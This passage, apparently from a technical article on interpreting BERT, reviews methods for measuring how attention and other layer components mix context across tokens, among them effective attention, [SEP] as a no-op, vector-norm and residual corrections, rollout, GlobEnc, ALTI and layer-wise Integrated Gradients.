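Mixing makes it hard to connect attention weights with input words. A second problem arises within a single head when the input is long. Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if the head's output uniquely determines them, and they proved that the weights are not identifiable when the input has more tokens than the head has dimensions (64 in BERT-base).

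With $A$ for the $n \times n$ table of attention weights and $V$ for the table of value vectors, which has $n$ rows and 64 columns, the head's output at all positions is $AV$. The number of independent rows in $V$, its rank, has an upper limit:

$$\operatorname{rank}(V) \le \min(n, 64)$$

When $n$ is greater than 64, some value vectors must be combinations of others. The head could then shift weight between tokens without changing its output. All the shifts $x$ with this property satisfy $x^\top V = 0$ and form the left null space of $V$, whose dimension is

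$$n - \operatorname{rank}(V) \ge n - 64$$

The shifted weights must still add up to 1, which removes one dimension, and none may be negative. A small enough shift keeps them all positive because the attention formula gives every token a weight above zero. For 128 tokens, this leaves at least 63 independent ways to change the attention from any position.

A tiny head with three tokens and value vectors of one number each shows the effect. Let the values be 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give

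$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 3 = 2$$

and the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also give 2. If these are the weights from the middle token, the attention distance is 0.4 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The distance doubles, but nothing later in the network can detect the difference.

A head's queries and keys produce one definite set of attention weights, but a feature of the attention map, such as a long average distance, may have no effect on the output.

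To remove the part without effect, Brunner and colleagues proposed *effective attention*, which subtracts from $A$ its projection onto the null space:

$$A^{\perp} = A - P_{\text{null}}(A)$$

This leaves the output unchanged, because $A^{\perp}V = AV$. In the three-token example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These numbers don't add up to 1, and effective attention can be negative, so it doesn't divide a head's attention into shares.

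The non-identifiability argument doesn't apply to short inputs. Brunner and colleagues found that ordinary and effective attention were identical for sequences of fewer than 64 tokens, and that the correlation between them fell as sequences grew longer. Most single sentences, including the 13-word one about the film, are well below that length. Pascual and colleagues kept their inputs to 64 tokens for this reason, so non-identifiability can't explain the mismatch they found. It does affect the attention maps that Clark and colleagues studied, because most of their segments were 128 tokens long.

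Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof considers how a head uses its weights but not how it produces them. Queries and keys have 64 numbers each, so the table of comparisons between them has a rank of at most 64, and a head may be unable to produce some of the alternative weights. They conclude that attention weights are unique more often than the proof suggests, but not always. This objection hardly affects effective attention, because weight in the null space has no effect on the output, whether or not the head could have produced different weights.

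In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) object that weights are hard to interpret if they can be negative and don't have to sum to 1. The weights in their alternative, "efficient attention", do sum to 1. They also present a proof that these weights are never negative, but the three-token head is a counterexample. If its ordinary weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, its efficient weights are about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

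### Whether attention to [SEP] does anything

How much this disagreement matters in practice depends largely on what attention to [SEP] does, since [SEP] receives over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. If this attention has no effect, about half of what the maps show in those layers is irrelevant to how BERT combines words. If [SEP] holds a summary of the text, the same attention could be BERT's main way of giving each word access to the whole input.

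Clark and colleagues rejected the second possibility, that [SEP] holds a summary of the text. To build up a summary, [SEP] would have to attend broadly to the text, but it gives more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP]. They suggest that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to contribute, so the weight has to go somewhere harmless. For example, in head 8-10, which links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP].

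*What Does BERT Look At?* measures how much a small change in each attention weight affects BERT's error in predicting masked words. From layer 5 upwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, changing that attention slightly has very little effect on the error.

This evidence is good but incomplete. The gradients cover only the masked-word task, not next-sentence prediction, where a summary of the text might matter more. They also describe only the effect of small changes to the attention weights. And [SEP] could have collected context in the early layers, before other tokens begin to attend to it heavily. If so, attending to itself in later layers would help it preserve that context. The [SEP] token's own share drops in layer 4, which fits this timing.

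Effective attention seems to support the no-op reading. When Brunner and colleagues used it to repeat the measurement on the same kind of Wikipedia segments, the peak at [SEP] in the middle layers and the sharp peak at punctuation between layers 10 and 12 disappeared. In one passage, they examined a layer 4 head whose ordinary attention went mostly to special tokens and nearby words. In the head's effective attention, the largest weight away from the diagonal linked "make" to an earlier "them", 48 positions away. They warn against drawing conclusions from a single case, but it shows that attention to special tokens can hide a long-distance link in a fairly early layer.

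Sun and Marasović (2021) tested this more widely in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on five tasks, analysed its effective attention instead of its ordinary attention, and sorted the maps with Kovaleva and colleagues' classifier. The tasks included RTE, which involves judging whether one text follows from another, and STS-B, which involves rating how similar two sentences are.

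| Task | Vertical maps, ordinary | Vertical maps, effective | Block maps, ordinary | Block maps, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 27.9% | 11.5% | 4.5% | 32.6% |
| MRPC | 31.8% | 13.0% | 3.4% | 25.5% |
| QNLI | 27.9% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 29.3% |
| SST-2 | 17.6% | 14.6% | 38.5% | 33.8% |
| STS-B | 35.5% | 13.6% | 4.0% | 36.0% |

Vertical maps, in which nearly all positions attend to the same special tokens, became less common on every task. Block maps became much more common on the four tasks with two-part inputs. Sun and Marasović also found that final-layer attention from [CLS] to [SEP] and punctuation fell on most tasks, but attention from [CLS] to itself didn't, which contradicts the single example from Brunner and colleagues.

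These changes are suspiciously large. Pairs in STS-B are usually much shorter than 64 tokens, so ordinary and effective attention should be the same for most of them, yet this task shows the largest increase in block maps. Padding may be responsible. Sun and Marasović set a maximum length of 128 tokens. If they padded shorter inputs to that length, the value vectors of the padding tokens would create a null space even for short texts, and the correction would have changed maps that didn't need it. The result from Brunner and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem because Clark's segments mostly contain 128 real tokens.

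Effective attention can also overstate a token's contribution in short inputs. In a long input, it gives no weight to a token whose value vector is exactly zero. But if an input has 40 tokens with independent value vectors, it leaves the weight on [SEP] unchanged, even if that token's value vector is so small that the head adds almost nothing. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) describes such a head in BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI. In some texts, the head gave nearly all its weight to [SEP] and punctuation, whose value vectors were small, so it barely changed the hidden states. In others, it gave some weight to other tokens and updated the hidden states selectively.

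Pascual and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about [SEP]. They traced heads with vertical attention maps back to the input and found that the influence came from many words, not mainly from [SEP]. They interpret this to mean that BERT stores general context at [SEP] and that heads in the middle layers retrieve it.

If they are right, information can travel from any word to any other in two steps, first to [SEP] and then to its destination. Sentence-wide integration would then be well under way in layers 6 to 10, not only at the top of the model. Attention distance would also be misleading, because information from a neighbouring word could arrive through a [SEP] 50 positions away. On the no-op reading, however, any integration in these layers depends on the smaller part of the attention that goes to other tokens, and researchers should leave out [SEP] when they measure how far attention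 reaches.

The attribution evidence fits both readings because each head's shares always add up to 1. Two heads that attend only to [SEP] can have the same input shares even if one head's gradients are a thousand times smaller than the other's. A broad spread therefore shows that the hidden state at [SEP] depends on many words, but not that a head passes on much of that information.

The two findings are compatible, since the hidden state of [SEP] may hold a good deal of context even if most heads that attend to it add almost nothing to the words' representations. Given the small gradients, this is probably the best account of the middle layers, but some heads could still transmit context. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), describes [CLS] and [SEP] as "global semantic aggregators" but also explains the attention they receive as surplus weight that has to go somewhere.

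*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that both mechanisms can exist in one network. The study examined transformers that process images as sequences of small patches. In the largest model examined closely, some heads in the early and middle layers sent their attention to a token whose value vector was less than a fifth of the usual size. Some deeper heads had similar attention maps, but the token they concentrated on had a value vector of normal size, so they added nearly the same vector at every position.

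Fesser and colleagues then set the value vectors to zero, which made little difference for the first type of head but substantially changed the final patch representations for the second. For the second type, replacing a value vector with one from the corresponding token in another image did much less damage than replacing it with one from an ordinary token. The shared contribution was therefore largely the same whatever the image showed, so even a contribution that the network depends on may carry little information about the particular input.

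The same experiment would help settle the question for BERT. Researchers could replace the value vectors at [SEP] in layers 6 to 10, first with zeros and then with vectors from an unrelated text. If neither change affected the hidden states of the words, the no-op reading would be right for those layers. If only the zeros affected them, [SEP] would supply something BERT needs that doesn't depend on the text. If [SEP] were integrating information from across the sentence, the vectors from the other text would also have to change the hidden states.

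## Adding value vectors and residual connections to the measurement

An attention weight doesn't show how much a head takes from [SEP] or any other token, because it leaves out the value vectors, the residual connection, layer normalisation and the feed-forward network. Since 2020, researchers have added these to the measurement one by one. These additions change how much context a layer seems to bring in, and could also change how distant that context seems.

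### The length of the value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, start from the fact that a head's output is a sum of vectors. Before a value vector joins the hidden state, the layer multiplies it by the head's part of the output matrix. With $f(z_j)$ for the result, the head's contribution at position $i$ and the share of it that comes from position $j$ are

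$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(z_j), \qquad w_{ij} = \lVert \alpha_{ij} f(z_j) \rVert = \alpha_{ij} \lVert f(z_j) \rVert$$

The weighted length $w_{ij}$ takes the place of the attention weight.

This can change attention distance a great deal. Suppose that a head splits its weight evenly between the next token and a [SEP] 100 positions away, so that its attention distance is 50.5. If the vector from [SEP] is only a tenth as long as the other, the weighted lengths are in the ratio 10 to 1, and the distance drops to

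$$\frac{10 \times 1 + 1 \times 100}{11} = 10$$

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to pre-trained BERT-base, using 992 of the Wikipedia segments that Clark and colleagues had collected. Within a head, the length of $f(z_j)$ typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average, so the correction is modest for most tokens, but it is large for [SEP]. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP], compared with −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The [SEP] vector therefore tends to be short where [SEP] gets the most attention, and its contribution is generally small. Kobayashi and colleagues take this as support for the no-op reading. Unlike effective attention, the correction also works on short inputs.

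Common words have shorter vectors too. A word's frequency rank (1 for the most common word) had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with attention weight. Many common words are determiners and prepositions, which usually appear near the words they belong with, so the correction may shrink some short links as well as the long ones to [SEP].

The study reports contributions by layer for four types of token, but not by distance. Correcting the attention distance would only require replacing $\alpha_{ij}$ with $w_{ij}$ in the formula for $D$. The corrected distance would probably be lower than the ordinary one in layers 6 to 10, where [SEP] gets over half of the attention.

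### How much of the old hidden state survives

In a second study, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, added the residual connection and the layer normalisation that follows attention. Normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and multiplies each number by a learned weight. Once the standard deviation of the whole vector is known, these operations apply to each part of the sum separately, so the output splits exactly into a part from other positions, $c_i$, a part from the position itself, $p_i$, and a constant. The second part includes both the residual copy and whatever attention the position gives to itself. The mixing ratio compares the lengths of the two parts:

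$$r_i = \frac{\lVert c_i \rVert}{\lVert c_i \rVert + \lVert p_i \rVert}$$

The table shows how the average ratio on the Wikipedia segments depends on which steps the calculation includes. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT trained without next-sentence prediction.

| Steps included | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
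| Weights and an assumed residual share of one half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights, value vectors and the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

When the measurement includes a layer's other steps as well as its attention weights, about four fifths of the result at a position comes from the position itself. Attention weights alone suggest that nearly all of it comes from context. The difference arises mainly because the vectors attention produces are much shorter than the hidden states to which the layer adds them. Across 25 BERT-base models trained from different random starting points, the mean share from context was 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

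A ratio of 18.8% seems to conflict with the gradient results of Brunner and colleagues, who found that a word's median share in its own hidden state is just 30.6% after a single layer. Part of the gap may come from how each method adds up the context. Suppose a position contributes a vector of length 4 and 100 other tokens each contribute one of length 0.1, all at right angles to one another. The sum of those 100 vectors has a length of only 1, so the mixing ratio is 1/5 and the position keeps 80%. Hidden Token Attribution instead sums the norms of its gradients. Summing the 100 lengths in the same way gives 10, which makes the position's share 4/14, or 29%. The methods also differ in that the gradient covers the feed-forward network and ignores the size of the inputs.

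The ratio is higher in the early layers than in the late ones, the opposite of what one might expect if the model did most of its integration in the last layers. The rank correlation between ratio and depth is −0.67 in BERT-base and −0.98 in RoBERTa-base. In the middle and deep layers of BERT-base, the ratio is 15 to 20% overall.

Attention distance could rise with depth while the layers move information less far overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early layer has a mixing ratio of 25% and its context comes from 10 positions away on average, while a late layer has a ratio of 15% and an average of 14 positions. If the part that stays in place counts as having a distance of zero, the overall average is 2.5 positions for the early layer and 2.1 for the late one.

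Masked tokens and [CLS] are exceptions. At masked tokens, the ratio is 19 to 30% in the middle and deep layers, which makes sense because BERT has to predict these words from their surroundings. At [CLS], the ratio in BERT-base is highest in the last or second-to-last layer. Kobayashi and colleagues connect this with next-sentence prediction, since the peak is in the first layer in RoBERTa, which was trained without that task. However, BERT-large was trained with it and also has its peak in the first layer, although its later layers still mix a fairly large amount of context into [CLS].

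The mixing ratio shows how mixing varies with layer depth but not with the distance between words, because it counts a neighbour and a word 50 positions away in the same sum.

### Rollout, flow and the residual share

To estimate cumulative reach from attention maps, one has to combine the layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of doing so. Attention rollout averages the heads in each layer, adds a fixed share $s$ for the residual connection and multiplies the resulting tables. With $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ for the averaged attention map of layer $\ell$ and $I$ for the identity matrix, in which each token has a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on the others,

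$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = s\,I + (1-s)\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)}, \qquad R^{(\ell)} = \hat{A}^{(\ell)} \hat{A}^{(\ell-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Each row of $R^{(\ell)}$ divides one hidden state among the input tokens. The product multiplies the weights along each path through the layers and sums the results over all paths. Abnar and Zuidema set $s$ to 0.5 because the layer adds the residual and the attention output with equal weight. However, the two vectors have different lengths, so they may not contribute equally to the sum.

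An input of two tokens shows how much the choice matters. If attention is uniform, each token gives half its attention to itself and half to the other. With $s = 0.5$, a token keeps 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 of its own hidden state in each layer and takes 0.25 from the other token. After two layers, information from the other token can have arrived in the first layer and stayed, or arrived in the second:

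$$0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.375$$

With $s = 0.8$, a token keeps 0.9 and takes 0.1, so the other token's share after two layers is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

In general the share after $\ell$ layers is $(1 - s^{\ell})/2$, which approaches one half.

| After layer | Other token's share, $s = 0.5$ | Other token's share, $s = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.18 |
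| 6 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The attention maps are identical in both cases, but mixing is nearly complete by layer 6 with the smaller residual share. With the larger residual share, the other token's contribution takes six layers to reach roughly the level it reaches after two layers with the smaller one.

In a long text, a token gives only a small part of its attention to itself, so a residual share of 0.8 corresponds to a mixing ratio of about 20%, close to the measured average. If every layer attends equally far in both directions and the text is long enough, each layer increases the variance of the distance over which influence spreads in proportion to $(1-s)$, where $s$ is the residual share. Twelve layers with $s = 0.5$ therefore spread influence as widely as 30 layers with $s = 0.8$. Rollout with a fixed share of one half can thus make BERT's deep layers look far more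 global than they are. It also exaggerates the contribution of the late layers most, because the measured mixing ratio falls with depth.

Attention flow uses the same tables but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. It calculates the most that could flow from a hidden state down to an input token, with each path limited by its narrowest pipe. In the two-token example with $s = 0.5$, each of the two paths to the other token can carry 0.25, for a total of 0.5, and the token itself gets 1.0. These values are upper limits instead of shares, so they don't have to add up to 1.

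Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer encoder trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token, measured how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared these changes with the scores at [CLS]. For ordinary attention, the rank correlation was 0.69 in layer 1, −0.11 in layer 3 and 0.29 in layer 6. For rollout, it rose from 0.32 in layer 1 to 0.71 in layer 6, while flow reached 0.70 by layer 3.

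On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentiment, the methods hardly differed. In the last layer, the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for ordinary attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, over only 100 examples. Rollout and flow can score every pair of positions at every layer, so they could be used to measure how influence varies with distance and depth, but these tests cover only which tokens matter at [CLS].

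The fixed share remains in use for encoders that process images. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies rollout with a share of 0.5 to estimate how much each patch of an image contributes to [CLS]. *GMAR* (2025), which uses gradients to weight the heads, describes rollout as a product of $\bar{A} + I$, which is twice $0.5\bar{A} + 0.5I$ and so gives the same relative shares. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) analyses rollout in a transformer that predicts a number from a set of features. It treats the result as a description of how attention passes information along, and explicitly not as the exact evolution of the hidden states. None of the three measures distances between words.

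### GlobEnc: measured residuals across all layers

*GlobEnc* replaces the attention maps in rollout with tables of vector lengths. For each pair of positions $i$ and $j$ in a layer, it measures the length of the part of the output at $i$ that comes from $j$ through the value vectors, the first residual connection and both layer normalisations. It then multiplies the tables from successive layers. The method leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward network, whose nonlinear function doesn't split into separate parts for each token.

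The study tested this on BERT-base fine-tuned for sentiment (SST-2), inference between sentences (MNLI) and hate speech detection (HateXplain). It compared each input token's score at [CLS] after the last layer with a gradient score for that token's effect on the answer. The table gives the average rank correlation between the two scores for each set of components included in the calculation.

| What rollout combines | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
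|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, fixed residual share | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, fixed residual share | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

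Replacing the fixed residual share with a measured one improves the result on every task, whether the calculation uses attention weights or vector lengths. This is good evidence that the error in the two-token example also matters in a real model.

The collapse when the calculation includes only the first normalisation is more surprising. A few of the learned weights in each normalisation are unusually large or small, and *GlobEnc* found that those in the first tend to be the opposite of those in the second. Including only one normalisation therefore distorts the result. The mixing ratios from 2021 may also be distorted, because their calculation stops after the first normalisation. Leaving that normalisation out changes their average only a little (from 18.8% to 22.3%), but the decline with depth needs to be checked with both normalisations included.

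*GlobEnc* concludes that BERT identifies the decisive tokens within the first few layers and that later layers change their order only slightly. On SST-2, the correlation was −0.47 after layer 1, 0.74 after layer 6 and 0.77 after layer 12. In the first few layers, [CLS] draws mostly on itself, and then the scores shift to words such as "meaningful" and "waste".

That fits poorly with the idea that the top layers bring the sentence together, at least at [CLS] in a model fine-tuned for sentiment. But a stable ranking doesn't mean processing is finished. The shares could keep changing without altering the order, and the model may still need the later layers to combine what it has gathered. *GlobEnc* warns that the order of the tokens doesn't determine the final decision. Researchers could sort the method's full table of scores at each layer by distance, but the study uses these tables to rank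 tokens.

### ALTI and DecompX

Vector lengths have a weakness of their own, because two long vectors may cancel each other out. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, propose a method called ALTI, which asks how close each token's vector is to the output of the attention block. The "distance" here is between vectors and has nothing to do with the positions of words. With $T_{ij}$ for the part of the output $y_i$ that comes from token $j$, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ for the sum of a vector's absolute values, the contribution before scaling is

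$$\max\left(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij} \rVert_1 \right)$$

ALTI scales these contributions so they add up to 1 and multiplies the tables across layers, as rollout does. For example, if three tokens contribute the vectors (4, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), the output is (4, 0) because the second and third cancel. Measuring by vector length would give the tokens 40%, 30% and 30%, whereas ALTI gives the first token 100%.

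Ferrando and colleagues tested the methods by removing tokens from the text. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the probability of the model's answer when the highest-scoring tokens are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the average drop when only those tokens remain, so lower is better. The figures are for BERT on SST-2 and on IMDB, a collection of longer film reviews.

| Method | SST-2, comprehensiveness | SST-2, sufficiency | IMDB, comprehensiveness | IMDB, sufficiency |
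|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.185 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.207 | 0.117 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.060 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.308 | 0.031 |

ALTI does best throughout. GlobEnc is again much better than rollout, but it does worse than Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. So GlobEnc's close agreement with a gradient score doesn't make it the best guide to which words the model's prediction depends on. These tests are also limited, because a text with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data.

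The second normalisation is essential to GlobEnc, but Ferrando and colleagues found that adding it to ALTI made a negligible difference. This is probably because ALTI adds up absolute values instead of squares, so a few extreme numbers affect its scores less.

The scores in these tests come from the last layer, at [CLS] for classification and at the masked verb for subject-verb agreement. They measure how important each token is to a prediction. The agreement task would suit a study of distance, because one could track the subject's share of the scores at the verb across layers and compare sentences with short and long gaps between subject and verb.

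A later method, *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023), keeps a separate vector for each input token's contribution instead of multiplying tables of scores. It carries these vectors through the model without mixing them between layers, then converts them into contributions to the prediction. The vectors preserve direction as well as length, so contributions can cancel in later layers. Modarressi and colleagues report that the method consistently outperforms gradient-based and earlier vector-based methods on standard faithfulness tests. Their evidence likewise concerns which tokens explain a prediction, although the separate vectors could in principle show how far influence has travelled after each layer.

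### What the feed-forward network changes

The feed-forward network processes each position separately, but it can still change how much each word contributes to the vector at that position. Suppose a vector consists of two numbers, 2 from "film" and −3 from "critics". A function that turns negative numbers into zero keeps the contribution from "film" and erases the one from "critics". BERT uses a smoother version of this function.

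In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) measured this effect with Integrated Gradients for the nonlinear step and exact decomposition for the rest. They compared the tables of contributions before and after each step, and defined the change as one minus the rank correlation between them. In BERT-base, the feed-forward network caused an average change of 0.21, with the largest effects in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11.

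The second residual connection and the normalisation after it undo most of this change. The residual connection adds back a vector that is more than twice as long as the feed-forward network's output in most layers, and the normalisation then shrinks the few dimensions in which the network's effect is concentrated. GlobEnc's omission of the network is therefore less serious than it sounds. However, the residual connection cancels less of the change in layers 10 and 11, so the omission may matter more near the top, where the three-stage account places sentence-wide integration.

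Kobayashi and colleagues also examined which pairs of tokens the network strengthens. One of the researchers labelled the 50 most strengthened pairs in each layer by hand. Many were pieces of one word, or words that form a fixed expression or a name. In the early layers, pairs of identical tokens at different positions were prominent, which the researchers consider consistent with a progression from simple to more advanced processing. This progression concerns the kind of relation between tokens. Identical tokens may be far apart, so the pattern does not support the idea that the early layers deal mainly with neighbours.

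## Measuring word-to-word contributions within one layer

Kobayashi and colleagues needed Integrated Gradients for only one step of a layer, the nonlinear function in the feed-forward network. In *LIG* (Layer-wise Integrated Gradients), Suzuki and colleagues apply it to everything between the hidden states that enter a layer and those that leave it. This measures each layer's reach and includes the steps that attention maps leave out. They base their description of the three stages on a single picture made with this method.

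### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Methods that rely on ordinary gradients, such as Hidden Token Attribution, can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so these methods give $x$ no credit, even though changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

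Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients as a remedy. The method starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for missing information, moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way. The contribution of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, da$$

where $a$ is the fraction of the path covered so far. For the function that flattens out, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The contribution of $x$ is therefore $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the whole change.

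The contributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice, a sum over a limited number of points replaces the integral, and completeness also provides a way to check that sum. They found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the right total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear.

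Completeness fixes the total but not how the inputs share it. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. With a baseline of (0, 0), the path runs through the points $(2a, 3a)$ and the contributions are

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 3a\, da = 3, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 2a\, da = 3$$

With a baseline of (2, 0), only the second input changes along the path:

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 0, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\, da = 6$$

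Both cases use the same function and input, and both pairs add up to 6. The split depends only on the baseline, and an input that equals its baseline gets an attribution of zero.

This can hide important inputs. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, imagine a medical model that correctly treats low blood sugar as dangerous. If the baseline is zero, a blood sugar of zero gets a contribution of zero, although that level would be fatal. Similarly, a black baseline image hides the importance of black pixels.

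Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. For text, they replace each word's vector with zeros. They acknowledge that this isn't a valid input, but argue that it works because training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. They also prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. The proof doesn't determine which baseline to use, and methods that average over several paths can satisfy the same conditions. If a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, and those inputs are 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives all the credit to the 1, whereas one such averaging method gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

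### From the hidden states entering a layer to those leaving it

Suzuki and colleagues analyse one layer and one output position $j$ at a time. They choose a baseline for every hidden state that enters the layer, then move all the hidden states together from their baselines to their actual values. At each point along the path, they recalculate the layer's output, including its attention weights. A word's contribution therefore also reflects its effect on how much attention the other words receive, unlike in the methods based on vector lengths, which take the attention weights as given.

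The output at position $j$ is a vector of 768 numbers, but Integrated Gradients needs a function with a single output. Suzuki and colleagues therefore use the length, or L2 norm, of the change in the output since the start of the path:

$$\mathcal{L}_j(a) = \left\lVert z_j^{\text{next}}(a) - z_j^{\text{next}}(0) \right\rVert_2$$

They calculate how much each of the 768 numbers in an incoming hidden state $z_i$ contributes to this length and add the results. Dividing this sum by the total change gives the normalised contribution $c_{ij}$ of position $i$. By completeness, the contributions to each output position add up to 1.

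Reducing the change to its length affects how words share the credit. Suppose a very simple layer adds the vector (3, 0) from "film" and (0, 4) from "critics". The total change is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Each word gets credit only to the extent that its vector points in the direction of the total change:

$$\frac{3 \times 3 + 0 \times 4}{5} = 1.8, \qquad \frac{0 \times 3 + 4 \times 4}{5} = 3.2$$

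This gives "film" 36% and "critics" 64%, compared with 43% and 57% by vector length. Vectors that cancel each other out are not counted as contributing, so this method avoids the problem that led Ferrando and colleagues to develop ALTI. However, a vector that points against the total change gets a negative contribution, and the other words' contributions can then add up to more than 100%.

Besides measuring the layer as a whole, Suzuki and colleagues measure it in two parts. The attention part runs from the incoming hidden states to the output of each head. The second part, which they call the MLP (multilayer perceptron, another name for the feed-forward network), runs from the 12 head outputs at a position to the hidden state that leaves the layer. It includes the residual connections and normalisations as well as the feed-forward network. With $c^{\text{att}}_{ijh}$ for the contribution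 of position $i$ to head $h$ at position $j$, and $c^{\text{mlp}}_{hj}$ for the contribution of that head to the final result, they recombine the parts by summing over the heads:

$$\hat{c}_{ij} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} c^{\text{att}}_{ijh}\; c^{\text{mlp}}_{hj}$$

For example, suppose there are only two heads. The first gets 80% of its output from "film" and contributes 25% of the result, while the second gets 10% from "film" and contributes 75%. The recombined contribution of "film" is

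$$0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.275$$

### Two baselines and a missing term

Suzuki and colleagues compare two main baselines for the hidden states. The zero baseline replaces each hidden state with a vector of zeros, and the own-token baseline ("Input Token Base") replaces each with the hidden state at the output position. For the output at "film", the own-token path starts with the hidden state of "film" at every position. All the keys are then identical, so each head attends uniformly and returns the value vector of "film". The contributions measure how much the other words move the output away from that starting point.

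As in the example of multiplying 2 by 3, these baselines can disagree inside a real attention head because the head multiplies one word's query by another word's key. With a zero baseline, both the query and the key grow along the path, so the two words share the credit for a good match. With the own-token baseline, the query stays at its actual value, so the other word gets all the credit.

Because the hidden state of "film" equals its own baseline, its own contribution is zero by construction. Suzuki and colleagues offer two ways to fill in this missing self term. One borrows the ratio between the word's own contribution and everyone else's from the zero baseline. Suppose that "film" contributes 6 and the other words 4 with the zero baseline, and that the other words contribute 2 with the own-token baseline. The missing term is then

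$$6 \times \frac{2}{4} = 3$$

After rescaling to the right total, "film" has 60% and the other words share 40%. The zero baseline determines how much comes from the word itself, and the own-token baseline determines how the other words divide the rest. Alternatively, the word's own share can be set to the head's attention weight on it, so that a weight of 0.1 gives it 10%. These fill-ins can differ widely, and Suzuki and colleagues leave open whether there is a uniquely correct one.

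### How closely the two parts match the whole layer

*LIG* quantifies how closely the recombined contributions $\hat{c}_{ij}$ match the whole-layer contributions $c_{ij}$. Suzuki and colleagues calculated both for BERT-base on 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank, the annotated news text also used in the tests of grammatical heads. For each output position in each layer, they took the L2 distance between the two lists of contributions, then averaged over all positions, layers and sentences. A distance of zero would mean perfect agreement.

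The table gives the smallest average gap for each whole-layer baseline and, for comparison, the third-smallest. All six use a zero baseline for the head outputs in the second part.

| Baseline for the whole layer | Baseline for the attention part | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Own token, self term filled in | 0.769 |
| Zero | Zero | 0.777 |
| Own token | Own token | 0.214 |
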